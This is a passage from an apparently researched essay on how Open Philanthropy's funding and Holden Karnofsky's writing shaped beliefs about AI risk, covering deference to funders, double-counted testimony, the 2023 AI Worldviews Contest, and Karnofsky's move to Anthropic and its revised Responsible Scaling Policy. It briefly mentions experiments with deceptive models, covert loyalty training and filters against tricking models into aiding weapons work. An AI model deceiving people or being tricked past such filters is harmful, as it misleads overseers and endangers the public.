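| Persuasion | Readers follow the argument and find it sound | People change their minds even if they don't know who wrote it and want nothing from the author |
| Selection | The funder picks people who already agree | Grantees held the view before they applied, and rejected applicants held it less often |
| Incentive | People profess agreement to get or keep money | Anonymous answers differ from public ones, or stated views change when the funding does |
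| Deference | People adopt the view because the funder seems well informed | Their estimates move when the funder's estimate moves, without any new argument |
| Status | Holding both money and ideas gives a person prestige, which makes the ideas attractive | The same text convinces more readers under a famous funder's name than under an unknown one |

### What the evidence shows about each route

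Karnofsky's own change of mind is the best documented case of persuasion. He rejected the Singularity Institute's argument in 2012 but made AI risk a priority in 2016, and because he recommended the grants, he had no funder to please. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, describes how that institute and the Future of Humanity Institute wrote most of the early influential articles and shaped the field's main concepts. So the funder had taken much of its view from the field before it helped to spread that view. However, Karnofsky did not weigh the arguments in isolation, since some of the people who held these beliefs became his advisers and housemates.

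There is less evidence about readers with no stake. The pilot study by Gates and Burns, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, didn't measure whether the readings changed anyone's mind. One reader complained that the study assumed the arguments were correct and treated disagreement as a framing problem. Asking the researchers why they disagree would be more informative.

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that people who didn't share Open Philanthropy's view of the world found it hard to become grantees its staff would be excited to fund, which more or less describes a selection effect. But a member of its AI governance staff wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2024 that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental premises, including whether AI poses a global catastrophic risk. These statements can both be true, because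 a funder with that many grantees can support many people who disagree with it and still favour those who agree. Measuring the effect would require knowing what applicants, including those Open Philanthropy turned down, believed before they applied.

A dispute at Rethink Priorities, a research group that relied on Open Philanthropy to fund much of its work on wild animal welfare, shows how funding can create pressure inside a grantee. Open Philanthropy asked one of the group's researchers about a proposed grant in that area. The researcher recommended the grant but added that the area was not very promising and that effective altruists shouldn't fund many people to study it. By the researcher's account, Rethink Priorities said this was not okay because Open Philanthropy was a main funder of that work.

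Rethink Priorities replied that it didn't censor its staff, but wanted advance notice when a researcher was about to tell a funder something that might cost a department its funding. Citing a later comment by the researcher, it also said the incident was not why the researcher resigned. The researcher answered that under the policy anyone could praise the area freely, but criticizing it meant sending an awkward message to busy directors, and ignoring Open Philanthropy's email would have been easier.

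In this case the funder had asked for a frank opinion and later said it helped. The pressure came from the grantee's own managers. The case has nothing to do with AI, and the researcher thought it might have been the only such instance in four years. A broader test may be possible, because Good Ventures has since withdrawn from a few smaller causes that made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking. Nobody seems to have checked whether its former grantees began to say different things in public, which would suggest they had held back before.

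*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey that asked 91 users of the forum and LessWrong whose views on when advanced AI would arrive they relied on most, second most and third most. The two most common answers were Cotra and the respondents themselves, each at least twice as common as any other. Karnofsky was in a middle group with Christiano, Yudkowsky and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

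Anyone could answer the survey, so its respondents may not be typical even of the two forums' users. Some may have said they relied on their own judgment because the community admires people who do. One forum user said that even views that felt independent were "very largely affected" by the dates Cotra and Kokotajlo had given. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* argued that detailed technical reasons are nearly always testimony, even when they don't look like it. For example, someone who reads Karnofsky's post on biological anchors may follow every step and still have to take the estimate of the brain's computing power on trust. That reader is partly persuaded and partly deferring, and probably couldn't say how much of each.

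Clarke's results also offer a little evidence that rank and money weren't what mattered most. Respondents named Cotra at least twice as often as Karnofsky, even though he ran the organization where she worked. His dates came mainly from her report, so respondents seem to have turned to the person who had done the work. This doesn't rule out an effect of Open Philanthropy's prestige, which helped both of them. In a question-and-answer session with its staff, one forum user compared its appeal to applicants with Harvard's, and had heard leaders of other organizations complain that their best candidates kept going to Open Philanthropy.

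### Rowe's account of deference to funders

Abraham Rowe's *On deference to funders*, posted on the forum on March 3, 2025, describes in the most detail how grantees treat funders. Rowe, who had worked at charities inside and outside effective altruism, found that people inside it took funders' opinions about their work very seriously. At charities outside it, he writes, people see even a large, thoughtful foundation as a useful third party whose opinions about their work deserve little weight.

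One organization he knew changed its strategy substantially because of about three sentences of written feedback, without first talking to the funder or anyone else. A second seemed to do much the same. Leaders at two organizations, both making important decisions, told him, in effect, that they didn't fully understand an argument but had moved a long way towards a funder's position because the funder seemed to think about it a lot. He had also seen people go ahead with projects that everyone involved considered a bad idea, because the funder liked them. One large grantmaker based its "evaluations" mainly on another funder's opinions, then funded programmes that achieved nothing, for reasons that were obvious to insiders beforehand.

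The two leaders were deferring, since they changed their beliefs, whereas the people who carried out projects they thought were bad kept their beliefs and did the work for the money.

Rowe called his post "extremely low-confidence." He had drafted it in November 2023, spent an hour updating it, and published it unfinished as a late entry for a week the forum sets aside for drafts. He withheld names to protect people, so nobody can check the anecdotes or tell how many concern AI. He also acknowledged good reasons to listen to funders, who can compare many projects, are less attached to any one of them, and have often thought hard about the field.

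Grantmakers hear too little bad news. If a meeting with a dominant funder goes badly, a charity's whole staff could lose their jobs, so its leaders have strong reasons to play down their mistakes. Rowe suspected that this was worse in animal welfare and global health than among organizations that work on catastrophic risks. A grant manager in animal welfare commented that a grantee had admitted the week before that a programme wasn't working, which was refreshing because it was so rare. A funder that publishes its beliefs may also hear too few objections to its arguments. It will hear from people who agree and from critics who don't need its money, but perhaps less often from grantees with doubts.

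One commenter had run a charity for seven years with only a minority of its money coming from effective altruists. They could "scarcely believe" the stories and asked why anyone would defer to people who knew far less about the work. But they also said that big charities outside effective altruism change their focus "like the wind" to reach new pots of money. Effective altruism may be unusual in that people who follow the money also come to believe the funder is right.

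In the comments, one reader suggested that Open Philanthropy's influence might come more from its power than from respect for its judgement, in which case an organization that depended on it would sensibly adjust its plans. Another replied that "updating beliefs is another" matter. People who do something for money may slowly convince themselves that it is important, because working on something they doubt is uncomfortable. An organization in that position should at least be honest internally about why it chose the work.

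The second commenter thought there was a case for giving Open Philanthropy's opinions roughly zero weight when forming one's own. Those opinions already decide much of what gets done. The resulting projects attract attention and produce successes that make the opinions look better, so anyone who also defers to Open Philanthropy is counting the same opinions twice.

### One source counted five times

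Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that AI will transform the world within a few decades. If she then reads a source good enough to triple her odds, they rise to 3 to 9, or 25 percent.

Suppose she hears the claim from five people instead: a podcast host, a course leader, two friends and a forum writer. All five are repeating that one source, but she treats them as independent and triples her odds five times. Her odds become 243 to 9, or 96 percent, although she has no more evidence than before.

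| People she hears it from | Correct probability if all repeat one source | Probability if she treats them as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 25% | 90% |
| 5 | 25% | 96% |

Real cases usually fall in between, because people who pass on an argument have often thought about it a bit. If each of the other four had checked enough of the reasoning to raise her odds by a further 20 percent, her probability should end up at about 41 percent.

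She could also make the opposite mistake and count the five as one source because they had the same funder. If each had studied the question separately and reached the same answer, the right estimate would be 96 percent, but she would stay at 25 percent. The right estimate depends on where they got the belief. Open Philanthropy supported several of the places where newcomers came across the series, but that alone doesn't mean everyone who worked there was repeating Karnofsky's views.

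People are not very good at accounting for whether reports come from independent sources. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports four experiments in which participants were just as confident in a conclusion when all the reports traced back to one primary source as when they came from several. This happened even right after participants had said that independent sources were more believable. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* reports more encouraging results from two later experiments on a mock social media site. With only a few posts, people gave repeated and independent sources about the same weight, but as the number of posts grew, they gave more weight to the independent ones. Neither study tested people who knew the subject well or had a financial interest in it.

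The commenter's suggestion to give the view of Open Philanthropy's staff zero weight therefore goes too far. The staff had spent thousands of hours on these questions, and ignoring their view would discard useful information. It makes more sense to count it once, though that requires knowing who else adopted the view from them.

### A critic who had Open Philanthropy's support

Becker-Kahn's essay is a counterexample to the idea that Open Philanthropy's money keeps people quiet. Open Philanthropy was one of four organizations that supported him while he prepared it. He published it under his own name, and it harshly criticizes the writing of Karnofsky, who led the organization's longtermist side at the time.

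This shows that support from Open Philanthropy didn't stop at least one person from attacking the series, but it is weak evidence of how many others held back. Suppose 100 people with such support had serious doubts about the series. An essay like this one would probably appear whether 90 of them felt free to publish or only 5. To tell the two situations apart, someone would have to find the people who said nothing.

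The acknowledgement also doesn't show what the money was for, whether Becker-Kahn still had it or hoped for more when he published, or what happened to him afterwards. A researcher with other job prospects risks less by being rude than the head of a charity with ten employees and one donor does.

In the 2024 forum discussion, one critic of Open Philanthropy agreed that it seemed happy to work with people who were highly critical of it. The critic's "honest best guess" was that this was much less true of Good Ventures, where the money came from. Grantees who share that guess have a reason to be careful, even if Open Philanthropy's staff are tolerant.

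### The case for a funder that publishes its beliefs

Karnofsky would have had a great deal of influence even if he had never written a blog post. Open Philanthropy was going to spend tens of millions of dollars a year on longtermist work based on what he and his colleagues believed. Its grants determined which research groups could hire and which courses could run. If he had kept his reasons to himself, the field would still have moved in the direction he favoured, but people would have understood less about why.

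Publishing those reasons let outsiders look for mistakes, which was the purpose of the worldview investigations. This worked to some extent, as Benjamin Jones, Luu and Becker-Kahn criticized specific claims, and Davidson accepted part of Jones's criticism. If the arguments had stayed in private documents, their flaws would have kept affecting grants, and far fewer people could have noticed them.

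Publication also makes double counting easier to avoid. A reader who knows that an idea came from Karnofsky can recognize it when a grantee repeats it. When an idea spreads through private meetings and funding decisions, people may hear it from several sources without learning where it began, so the sources seem more independent than they are.

Applicants also try to please a funder that stays silent about its views, but they have to guess what it wants, and they often guess wrong. The member of the AI governance staff wrote in 2024 that most of the theories they had seen about why Open Philanthropy had declined to fund something were mistaken. In the same discussion, a reader had to ask before it became clear that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. The reader didn't object to the donors' choice, but pointed out that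 people planning their careers needed to know about it.

The head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that worked with the US Congress, wrote that the group never learned what its donors expected for about $2 million, whether edits to legislation, press coverage or meetings with officials. Clear expectations in 2023, the head wrote, might have led the group to refocus its work or turn the job down, which would have saved the donors a lot of money.

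In a similar exchange under Rowe's post, the charity leader who was amazed by the deference said that funders outside effective altruism usually gave little feedback and never asked for major changes. Another reader wondered whether that was better, since a funder who rejects an application without explanation withholds something useful.

These arguments strongly support publishing beliefs and the reasons for them. They support the series a little less strongly, because it was also meant to persuade. But a readable summary of a funder's beliefs will nearly always persuade some people, and it would be odd to ask Karnofsky to write a less convincing one.

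### The AI Worldviews Contest

Open Philanthropy's most direct attempt to get its beliefs criticized was an essay contest. In *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2022) explained that the organization wanted to test its arguments about AI continually. The contest ran from March to May 31, 2023, with $225,000 for six winning essays. Entrants could address the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043, or the chance that, if such a system exists by 2070, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe by losing control of it.

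According to its contest rules, Open Philanthropy chose employees as judges and kept their names secret so that nobody could write for one person's tastes. Two thirds of the marks depended on how far an essay changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest on how well it clarified the concepts. Open Philanthropy told entrants that the published work of Open Philanthropy, Cotra, Karnofsky, Carlsmith and Davidson broadly represented the panel's views. Entrants could also write about PASTA. In effect, Open Philanthropy was paying people to argue with the series before judges who mostly agreed with it.

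The judges' estimates ranged from about 10 to 45 percent for artificial general intelligence by 2043, and from about 5 to 50 percent for catastrophe. The most worried judge put the odds of catastrophe about 19 times as high as the least worried judge did.

*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reported on September 30 that the contest had received 135 entries. Most of the winning titles were sceptical. One first prize went to an essay by Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets were not expecting advanced AI within 30 years. Another winner put the chance of deceptive AI by default at less than 1 percent. Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a forecasting tournament on existential risk, which it called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".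 It had recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's future research the previous December, so at least one large grantee had produced evidence against its funder's position and received a prize for it.

Readers immediately asked whether any of this had changed Open Philanthropy's mind, and some were upset because the list of winners made it look as if the funder had become less worried about AI. Schukraft replied that Open Philanthropy had no single view and that he wouldn't interpret the essays as "collectively moving our views a ton". He was not surprised that the best challenges came from sceptics. Another reader asked which judges had changed their estimates and why, but Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published any figures. It had released the range of the judges' beliefs before the contest, so releasing the range afterwards would have taken almost no effort, and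 outsiders would have learned much more from it than from the prizes.

The prizes were also small, at about half a percent of what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety that year. And a competition can spread a view even while inviting criticism of it. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* lists prize competitions, online communities, forecasting and research papers as four ways the field develops and passes on its ideas. People who entered this competition spent weeks on questions Open Philanthropy had chosen, in terms its staff had defined, and anyone who thought the funder should be asking about something else had nowhere to say so.

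### More funders

The obvious remedy for one funder having too much influence is to have several funders. In August 2023 Open Philanthropy and EA Funds, which makes smaller grants from public donations, began to separate. They had been closely tied. The chairs of EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund and EA Infrastructure Fund both worked at Open Philanthropy. Their supervisor there, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds and regularly advised the head of EA Funds. Open Philanthropy also paid EA Funds' whole operations budget.

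*EA Funds organisational update* lists several aims for the separation, including making people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy and making EA Funds feel less beholden to it. Both chairs agreed to step down, and a different board member took over from Zabel. Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant with a promise to add $2 for every $1 from other donors for six months, up to $3.5 million per fund.

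By December 21, the Long-Term Future Fund had received the full match, but the EA Infrastructure Fund had received only $1.3 million. As intended, the match gave other donors a say in how much each fund got. It did less to reduce dependence on Open Philanthropy, which still supplied two-thirds of the money raised this way. Nobody seems to have measured whether people became more willing to disagree.

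The Long-Term Future Fund's managers decided in 2026 to close it. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives reasons including legal complications, other opportunities for the managers and the arrival of many more funders since 2017. A new Transformative AI Fund, started with a seed grant of about $1 million, took over part of its role. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* promises quarterly reports on what the new fund supports and why.

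Much of the old fund's remaining money is going through Lightcone Commons, a platform where evaluators rank projects and each donor chooses which evaluators to defer to and in what proportion. This at least makes the deference explicit. The first round is expected to give away $15 million to $25 million, and its donors include Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also funds Good Ventures. One reader noted that in such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

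*Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* quotes an estimate that the pledges of Anthropic's seven co-founders, one of whom is Karnofsky's wife, could be worth $37.8 billion, nearly ten times everything Coefficient Giving has given away. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government funding for the field overtook philanthropy around 2023, when national institutes began to pay for research. Coefficient Giving accounted for more than 70 percent of philanthropic grants in 2025, but that figure excludes government money and so overstates its overall position.

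More funders would help applicants, since a rejection from one would matter less, but they would do less to diversify beliefs if the new funders had learned about AI from the same people. Government institutes may add more variety than new philanthropists because they answer to ministers and can hire from outside the community. Some of their staff do come from it, though.

### Reviewers, disclosure and separate jobs

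Open Philanthropy already used outside reviewers for the research behind the series, but it had no similar system for grants and had defended letting a few well-informed people decide. A commenter on Rowe's post suggested having people with relevant knowledge review each proposal, as government science agencies do. The head of the Center for AI Policy went further, proposing written criteria with points for each and a panel of independent judges whose scores funders would average. Funders could overrule the result if they explained why.

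That proposal came with an informal study of the five largest institutional funders of AI safety, which found no formal criteria for most AI governance applications. The funders saw a draft in advance, and none of their corrections changed this conclusion. The author's group had struggled with unclear donors, so the author had a stake in the question. Panels, though, tend to be slow and may reject the unusual bets that Open Philanthropy wanted to make. If the reviewers all came from the same community, they might not add much. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside universities, and so escaped academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

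Disclosure is easier. Karnofsky named the funding ties of most organizations he recommended in 2023, and 80,000 Hours told listeners where its funding came from. This helps people allow for a financial interest, but it doesn't show them where a belief came from. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* proposes that people say this directly, and offers sample wordings. Someone might explain that they had put their own numbers into Cotra's model after half an hour's thought, or that they deferred to her because she seemed to have thought about it most. If the newcomer's five acquaintances had spoken like this, she would have known to stop at 25 percent.

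The last remedy is to have different people do the advocacy and decide on grants. In a comment on his own post, Rowe worried that effective altruism gives funders social influence on top of their money, for example by inviting them to give keynote speeches. In animal welfare, he said, people who don't make grants have most of the social influence, and some have objected to inviting funders to speak at conferences.

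The closest thing to a rule separating funding from advocacy is EA Funds' 2023 statement that it was unlikely to let anyone chair one of its funds while working at Open Philanthropy. EA Funds said this was not a strong commitment, and it concerns only the separation of one funder from another. Nothing suggests that Open Philanthropy considered a stricter arrangement for Karnofsky in 2021. It could have asked a colleague to decide on grants to organizations that taught from the series or that he recommended to readers. That would have removed a conflict of interest fairly easily, but not the deference, because everyone who read the blog knew where he worked.

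## From grantmaker to Anthropic employee (2023–2026)

Karnofsky eventually separated his advocacy from his grantmaking by giving up the grantmaking. He left in stages over more than a year and then joined Anthropic, where his wife is president.

### Leaving Open Philanthropy

Karnofsky announced a leave of absence on February 23, 2023, the same month he published his advice to workers, companies and governments. In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that he would be away from March 8 for about three months, possibly longer, with Alexander Berger as sole chief executive. He thought transformative AI might arrive within the decade, though he put the chance below 50 percent, and he suspected he could help more by working on the problem directly than by choosing grants. He wanted to start with safety standards, under which AI companies would agree not to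 build or release systems that an outside evaluation found too dangerous. He had also never meant to run one organization forever, and had been discussing his exit with Berger, Tuna and Moskovitz since 2018.

One forum user was confused by this, since the head of the largest funder seemed to have more influence over AI safety than almost anyone. Moskovitz replied that he was "frankly somewhat relieved", because the need was urgent and very few people knew the subject as well as Karnofsky did.

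Karnofsky's part in running the organization ended in July 2023, according to Berger (2024) in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, and he never resumed it. On April 29, 2024, he left the staff to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. Karnofsky (2024), in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, explained that he no longer did much grantmaking and that confusion about this was a significant problem, especially given his marriage. He wrote that philanthropy came with "particular power dynamics that I'd like to move away from". He stayed on Open Philanthropy's board "at least for the time being", and it is unclear whether he gave up the seat when he joined Anthropic.

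At Carnegie he studied which AI abilities could raise the risk of a global catastrophe and how to notice them early. By about the autumn of 2024 he was also spending a lot of his time advising Anthropic on its safety policy, and in January 2025 he joined full-time to work mainly on that policy. Fortune (2025) reported the hire on February 13. The Carnegie Endowment's *Holden Karnofsky* page now lists him as a former visiting scholar. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, after he had left.

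He has more or less stopped writing on his blog, Cold Takes. On its *About (+highlights)* page, he says he doesn't expect "many or any new pieces", and the page still lists him at Carnegie. The series remains online in all its formats. In March 2023 he told a reader that the book version was "quite half-baked" and that he would like to rework it, but didn't know whether he ever would.

### His family's stake in Anthropic

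Anthropic was months old when the series came out. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, led by Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough. Karnofsky's term on OpenAI's board also ended in 2021. He acknowledged on Cold Takes that his wife read early drafts of the series and that Dario Amodei was one of the closest sources of its ideas.

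In 2023, soon after Karnofsky disclosed his wife's shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, a forum user called Ofer noted that Open Philanthropy had moved away from publishing such relationships in 2017 and asked what he would do from now on. Karnofsky answered on March 22 that his wife had made a pledge, not legally binding, to donate 80 percent of her Anthropic shares, but had not pledged any of her OpenAI shares. He said he regularly opened meetings by mentioning the conflict. He thought he might have to limit himself to advising without formal power, or even stay out of work on safety standards entirely.

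When Karnofsky moved to Carnegie, another user, Adam Scholl, guessed that Karnofsky might be one of the ten people with the most to lose from a pause in AI development, and asked whether the couple would sell their shares. Karnofsky replied in May 2024 that this was his wife's decision, that her shares carried important voting rights, and that selling them wouldn't make him impartial about a company she ran. People would have to judge his arguments with the conflict in mind. The answer was candid but left out the size of the stake. Selling wouldn't have removed the conflict completely, but that is a weak reason to keep shares worth billions of dollars.

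Karnofsky was in charge of Open Philanthropy's AI grantmaking from Anthropic's founding until March 2023. He did not say in either of his two announcements whether he had recused himself from any grants in that period, and there seems to be no public record of any recusal. Grants to other recipients could also affect Anthropic, because Open Philanthropy paid people to test AI companies' models, propose rules for the companies and train their future employees.

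The stake has since become extremely valuable. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and the company closed that day worth about $1.76 trillion, though Nolan reports that its value then slipped closer to $1 trillion. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Daniela Amodei is both president and chair of the board. She and the six other co-founders jointly own a company that holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. However, a separate trust elects most of the directors, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic.

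The pledges reduce the conflict but don't remove it. If the co-founders' pledges are worth the estimated $37.8 billion and each of the seven has pledged 80 percent, they would keep about $9.5 billion between them, or $1.35 billion each if their holdings are equal. They could also change their minds. Anthropic describes Dario Amodei's 80 percent pledge as "voluntary, revocable" (Dina, 2026, *Dario Amodei's 80% pledge is 'voluntary, revocable', Anthropic says*).

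### The donors' shares

Open Philanthropy's main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, also had a stake in Anthropic. According to a *New York Times* article from the day of the listing, quoted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and served as a nonvoting observer on its board. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their shares, now worth billions, into a nonprofit so they wouldn't personally profit from selling them. Their spokesman declined to say which nonprofit. It could be Good Ventures, but the article doesn't establish that the foundation owns any of Anthropic.

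The transfer removed the couple's personal gain. But if the nonprofit pays for grants, its budget still rises and falls with Anthropic's share price, and some of those grants may go to people whose work is to criticize Anthropic or slow it down. Moskovitz doesn't seem to have become less critical of the company. He told the *Times* that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down.

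### Tigers and prisoners

Karnofsky disagrees with Moskovitz about what Anthropic should do, though he would also like AI development to be slower. He explained why in a third long interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in July 2025 and published by 80,000 Hours that October as *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

Many people who worry about AI see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. On this view, each company would most like to race while its rival slows down, but would rather both slow down than both race. Each is better off racing whatever the other does, so both race, even though both would gain from an enforceable agreement to stop. They see a company that races as part of the problem, like someone who litters.

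Karnofsky rejects this because he thinks too many of the companies have different preferences. A company that doesn't believe in the danger, or doesn't mind it, would rather have everybody race than have everybody slow down. It would see an agreement to slow down as a loss, and it would welcome a cautious rival's withdrawal. He compares the situation to being in the wilderness with tigers that are trying to kill you, where fighting back doesn't betray any agreement with them.

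Wiblin asked whether the others would slow down at all if Anthropic dropped out. Karnofsky thought progress would slow a little, mostly because fewer talented people would be working on it. Even if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, he expected only "a slight slowing down", and he thought the loss of their influence would outweigh it.

This is a good argument against expecting one company's withdrawal to stop the race, but it is less useful for deciding how hard a cautious company should compete while it stays in. When he made a similar case on LessWrong a few months later, a reader objected that a careful developer stops being careful if it keeps up with a reckless one by moving just as fast. Another reader thought he treated political will too much as something outside the companies' control, when the leading companies could help create it by telling the public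 that a pause is possible and desirable. METR's estimate that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace of improvement makes both objections stronger than they were in 2025.

The table compares the interview and his later writing with what he had said before.

| Subject | 2021 | 2023–2024 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI | Weighed caution against competition, and feared people would overrate competition | Would pause AI development if it were up to him | Would still like it slower, but opposes withdrawing from the race |
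| Useful work | A few "robustly helpful" actions, and otherwise vigilance | Particular jobs and employers | 39 specific projects |
| A careful AI company | Possibly worth backing, but easy to overrate | One of four parts of his plan | Can reduce risk in ways open only to a company at the frontier |
| Promises to stop | Not a main subject | Companies should decide in advance what would make them stop | A company shouldn't commit in advance to stopping alone |

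His view of the stakes has hardly changed since the series. In the interview he called AI potentially "the second advanced species ever". Asked to rate humanity's handling of AI from 0 to 10, he said probably close to 0, but he still gave roughly even odds that things would go well.

Karnofsky's practical advice changed most. In 2021 he could only ask most readers to prepare, but by 2025 he saw far more work than people to do it. He still recommended experiments with deceptive models, as he had in 2023. He also wanted engineers to prevent anyone from secretly training a model to be loyal to one person, and others to write policies on how AI systems and people should treat each other. Most of these projects give clear feedback, which AI safety work rarely did before. He thought it was "insane" for interested people not to have at least tried to get a job in the field.

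He said that this abundance of work was one reason he joined Anthropic. He also thought a leading company could make safety measures so cheap that its rivals would copy them, try out rules that governments might later impose, and tell the world what its models could do. He said that nobody would see him as neutral wherever he worked, because of his wife's position. That is true, and his job title now at least makes the conflict obvious. But in 2021 he had warned that people are too sure who the good guys are and that speeding up a favourite company can be lucrative, and few people seem to fit both warnings more directly than he does.

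### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its published plan for keeping safeguards in step with its models' abilities. The original version, from 2023, used "if-then" rules. If a model could do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, then Anthropic had to have particular protections in place, and most readers understood that it would otherwise delay training or release. Version 3, released in February 2026, removes this link and no longer implies that Anthropic will stop on its own if the protections aren't ready. It recommends what the whole industry should do to keep risks low. Anthropic itself promises to publish a Roadmap of its planned safety work and regular Risk Reports on how dangerous its models are, including those it uses only internally.

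Karnofsky had helped invent such policies with METR in 2023. He started pushing for the new version in February 2025, a month after joining Anthropic, and defended it in a long personal post on LessWrong the day it came out.

He thought the old rules had worked when the target was difficult but possible. Anthropic had to make it much harder for people to trick its models into helping with chemical or biological weapons. That meant building filters, running them cheaply across its products and dealing with customers whose harmless requests they blocked. Many departments had to cooperate, and he doubted they would have done so without the policy. (He wasn't certain that it had been the best use of all that effort.)

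The next levels required protection against theft by state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would reach those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to provide that protection in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be the same. He thought either would be a mistake for one company acting alone. The rule was also distorting Anthropic's judgement, because staff had a strong reason to conclude that a model was still below the threshold. The opposite conclusion could shut down the company, which made it harder to write an honest report on risk.

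This last point is persuasive, but an honest report then needs to have some other effect. Under version 3, Anthropic could conclude that a model is very dangerous, publish its reasons and carry on. It would have to discuss its competitors and explain what it had done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Karnofsky acknowledged that nothing in the text forces a company to write these documents well, and that they depend on employees who take them seriously.

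### What he had promised before

Many readers thought Anthropic had broken its word. One of them pointed to *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a report Karnofsky had written while at Carnegie. It describes commitments to have certain protections in place once a model has certain abilities and, if needed, to delay development until they are ready. The reader found it hard to reconcile the report with Karnofsky's new claim that unilateral commitments to pause had never been a good idea.

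Karnofsky answered that he had always expected such policies to work mainly by preparing the way for regulation that would bind everyone, rather than by getting one company to pause voluntarily. The same report suggested an escape clause that would let a company drop its commitments if a rival that ignored them was close to building more capable models. METR's first post on the idea had contained a similar clause.

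Karnofsky's record mostly supports him. As early as February 2023, he advised companies to keep such commitments non-binding. But he didn't always mention the exceptions. When he joined Carnegie, he summarized his work as promoting "precommitments" to have enough protection in time or pause until it was ready. Anyone who read only that would have expected a company with such a policy to stop. METR's escape clause was more demanding than version 3. A company that used it was supposed to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe and that its systems posed an immediate catastrophic risk. Karnofsky now thinks that language was too strong, because a company may go a long time without being able to show either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous.

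The dispute reflects worse on Anthropic than on Karnofsky. One critic was fairly satisfied with what Karnofsky had said over the years, but reported that Anthropic employees had insisted more than a dozen times that the policy was binding on the company. Karnofsky said he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what, though he guessed there was some truth in the complaint. He wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression of being a one-sided commitment.

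Critics also asked what a commitment is worth if a company can rewrite it. Karnofsky replied that the revision had taken a year of hard work, so Anthropic could hardly change the policy at will. He wanted revisions to take some effort, but less than this one did. His reply doesn't resolve the objection, because he judges a revision by whether the new rules are better, while the critics wanted a promise that would hold even after the company changed its mind.

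### Carlsmith makes the same move

Joe Carlsmith, who had led the worldview investigations, left Open Philanthropy on October 31, 2025. He joined Anthropic in mid-November to help write the document describing how Claude, its AI model, should think and behave. Carlsmith thought he was unusually well suited to this work and that it might be the best way for him to help, though he wasn't sure. He had also been writing about AI companies from a distance for years and wanted to see how they worked.

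Carlsmith was blunt about his new employer. He thought the technology that Anthropic and its rivals were building had at least a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic itself had "a serious chance" of playing an important part in that. He thought no company had an adequate plan. The best one he knew of, which he had spent much of the previous year working out, was either to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the alignment problem for people. Karnofsky's hopes rest on much the same plan, though he sounds more optimistic about it. Carlsmith wrote that in a wiser world, nobody would allow Anthropic or any other company to build superintelligence with today's knowledge.

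He went anyway because he thought the world was probably better off with Anthropic than without it. In his view, its ability to test safety practices, share evidence of danger and support regulation outweighed what it added to the race. He was less confident of this than he wanted to be, but he didn't think his choice depended on it, since a person can do good inside an organization that does harm overall. He admitted that safety researchers were already too concentrated at Anthropic and that he was making this worse. He and the company had also agreed that he could write freely about AI, as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself and got approval for anything about his work there.

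In the comments, a reader asked Carlsmith why someone in his position would accept shares that would lose value if he concluded that a model was unsafe. Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real but that he didn't turn down so much money casually. He wanted to be able to donate it, but also mentioned security, his family and the freedom to pay for his own projects. He would take the shares for now and keep thinking about it. A colleague explained that Anthropic matched fairly early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their shares, so refusing the shares would cost charities money too.

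### Two ways to read the career

A suspicious reader could say that Karnofsky's thesis served a company close to him. If AI will determine humanity's future, a careful AI company is a noble cause as well as a business. People who believe this will work for it, invest in it and forgive it a lot. During the argument about version 3, one LessWrong commenter was astonished that people had written so much about the change without mentioning that Karnofsky was about to become very rich through his marriage.

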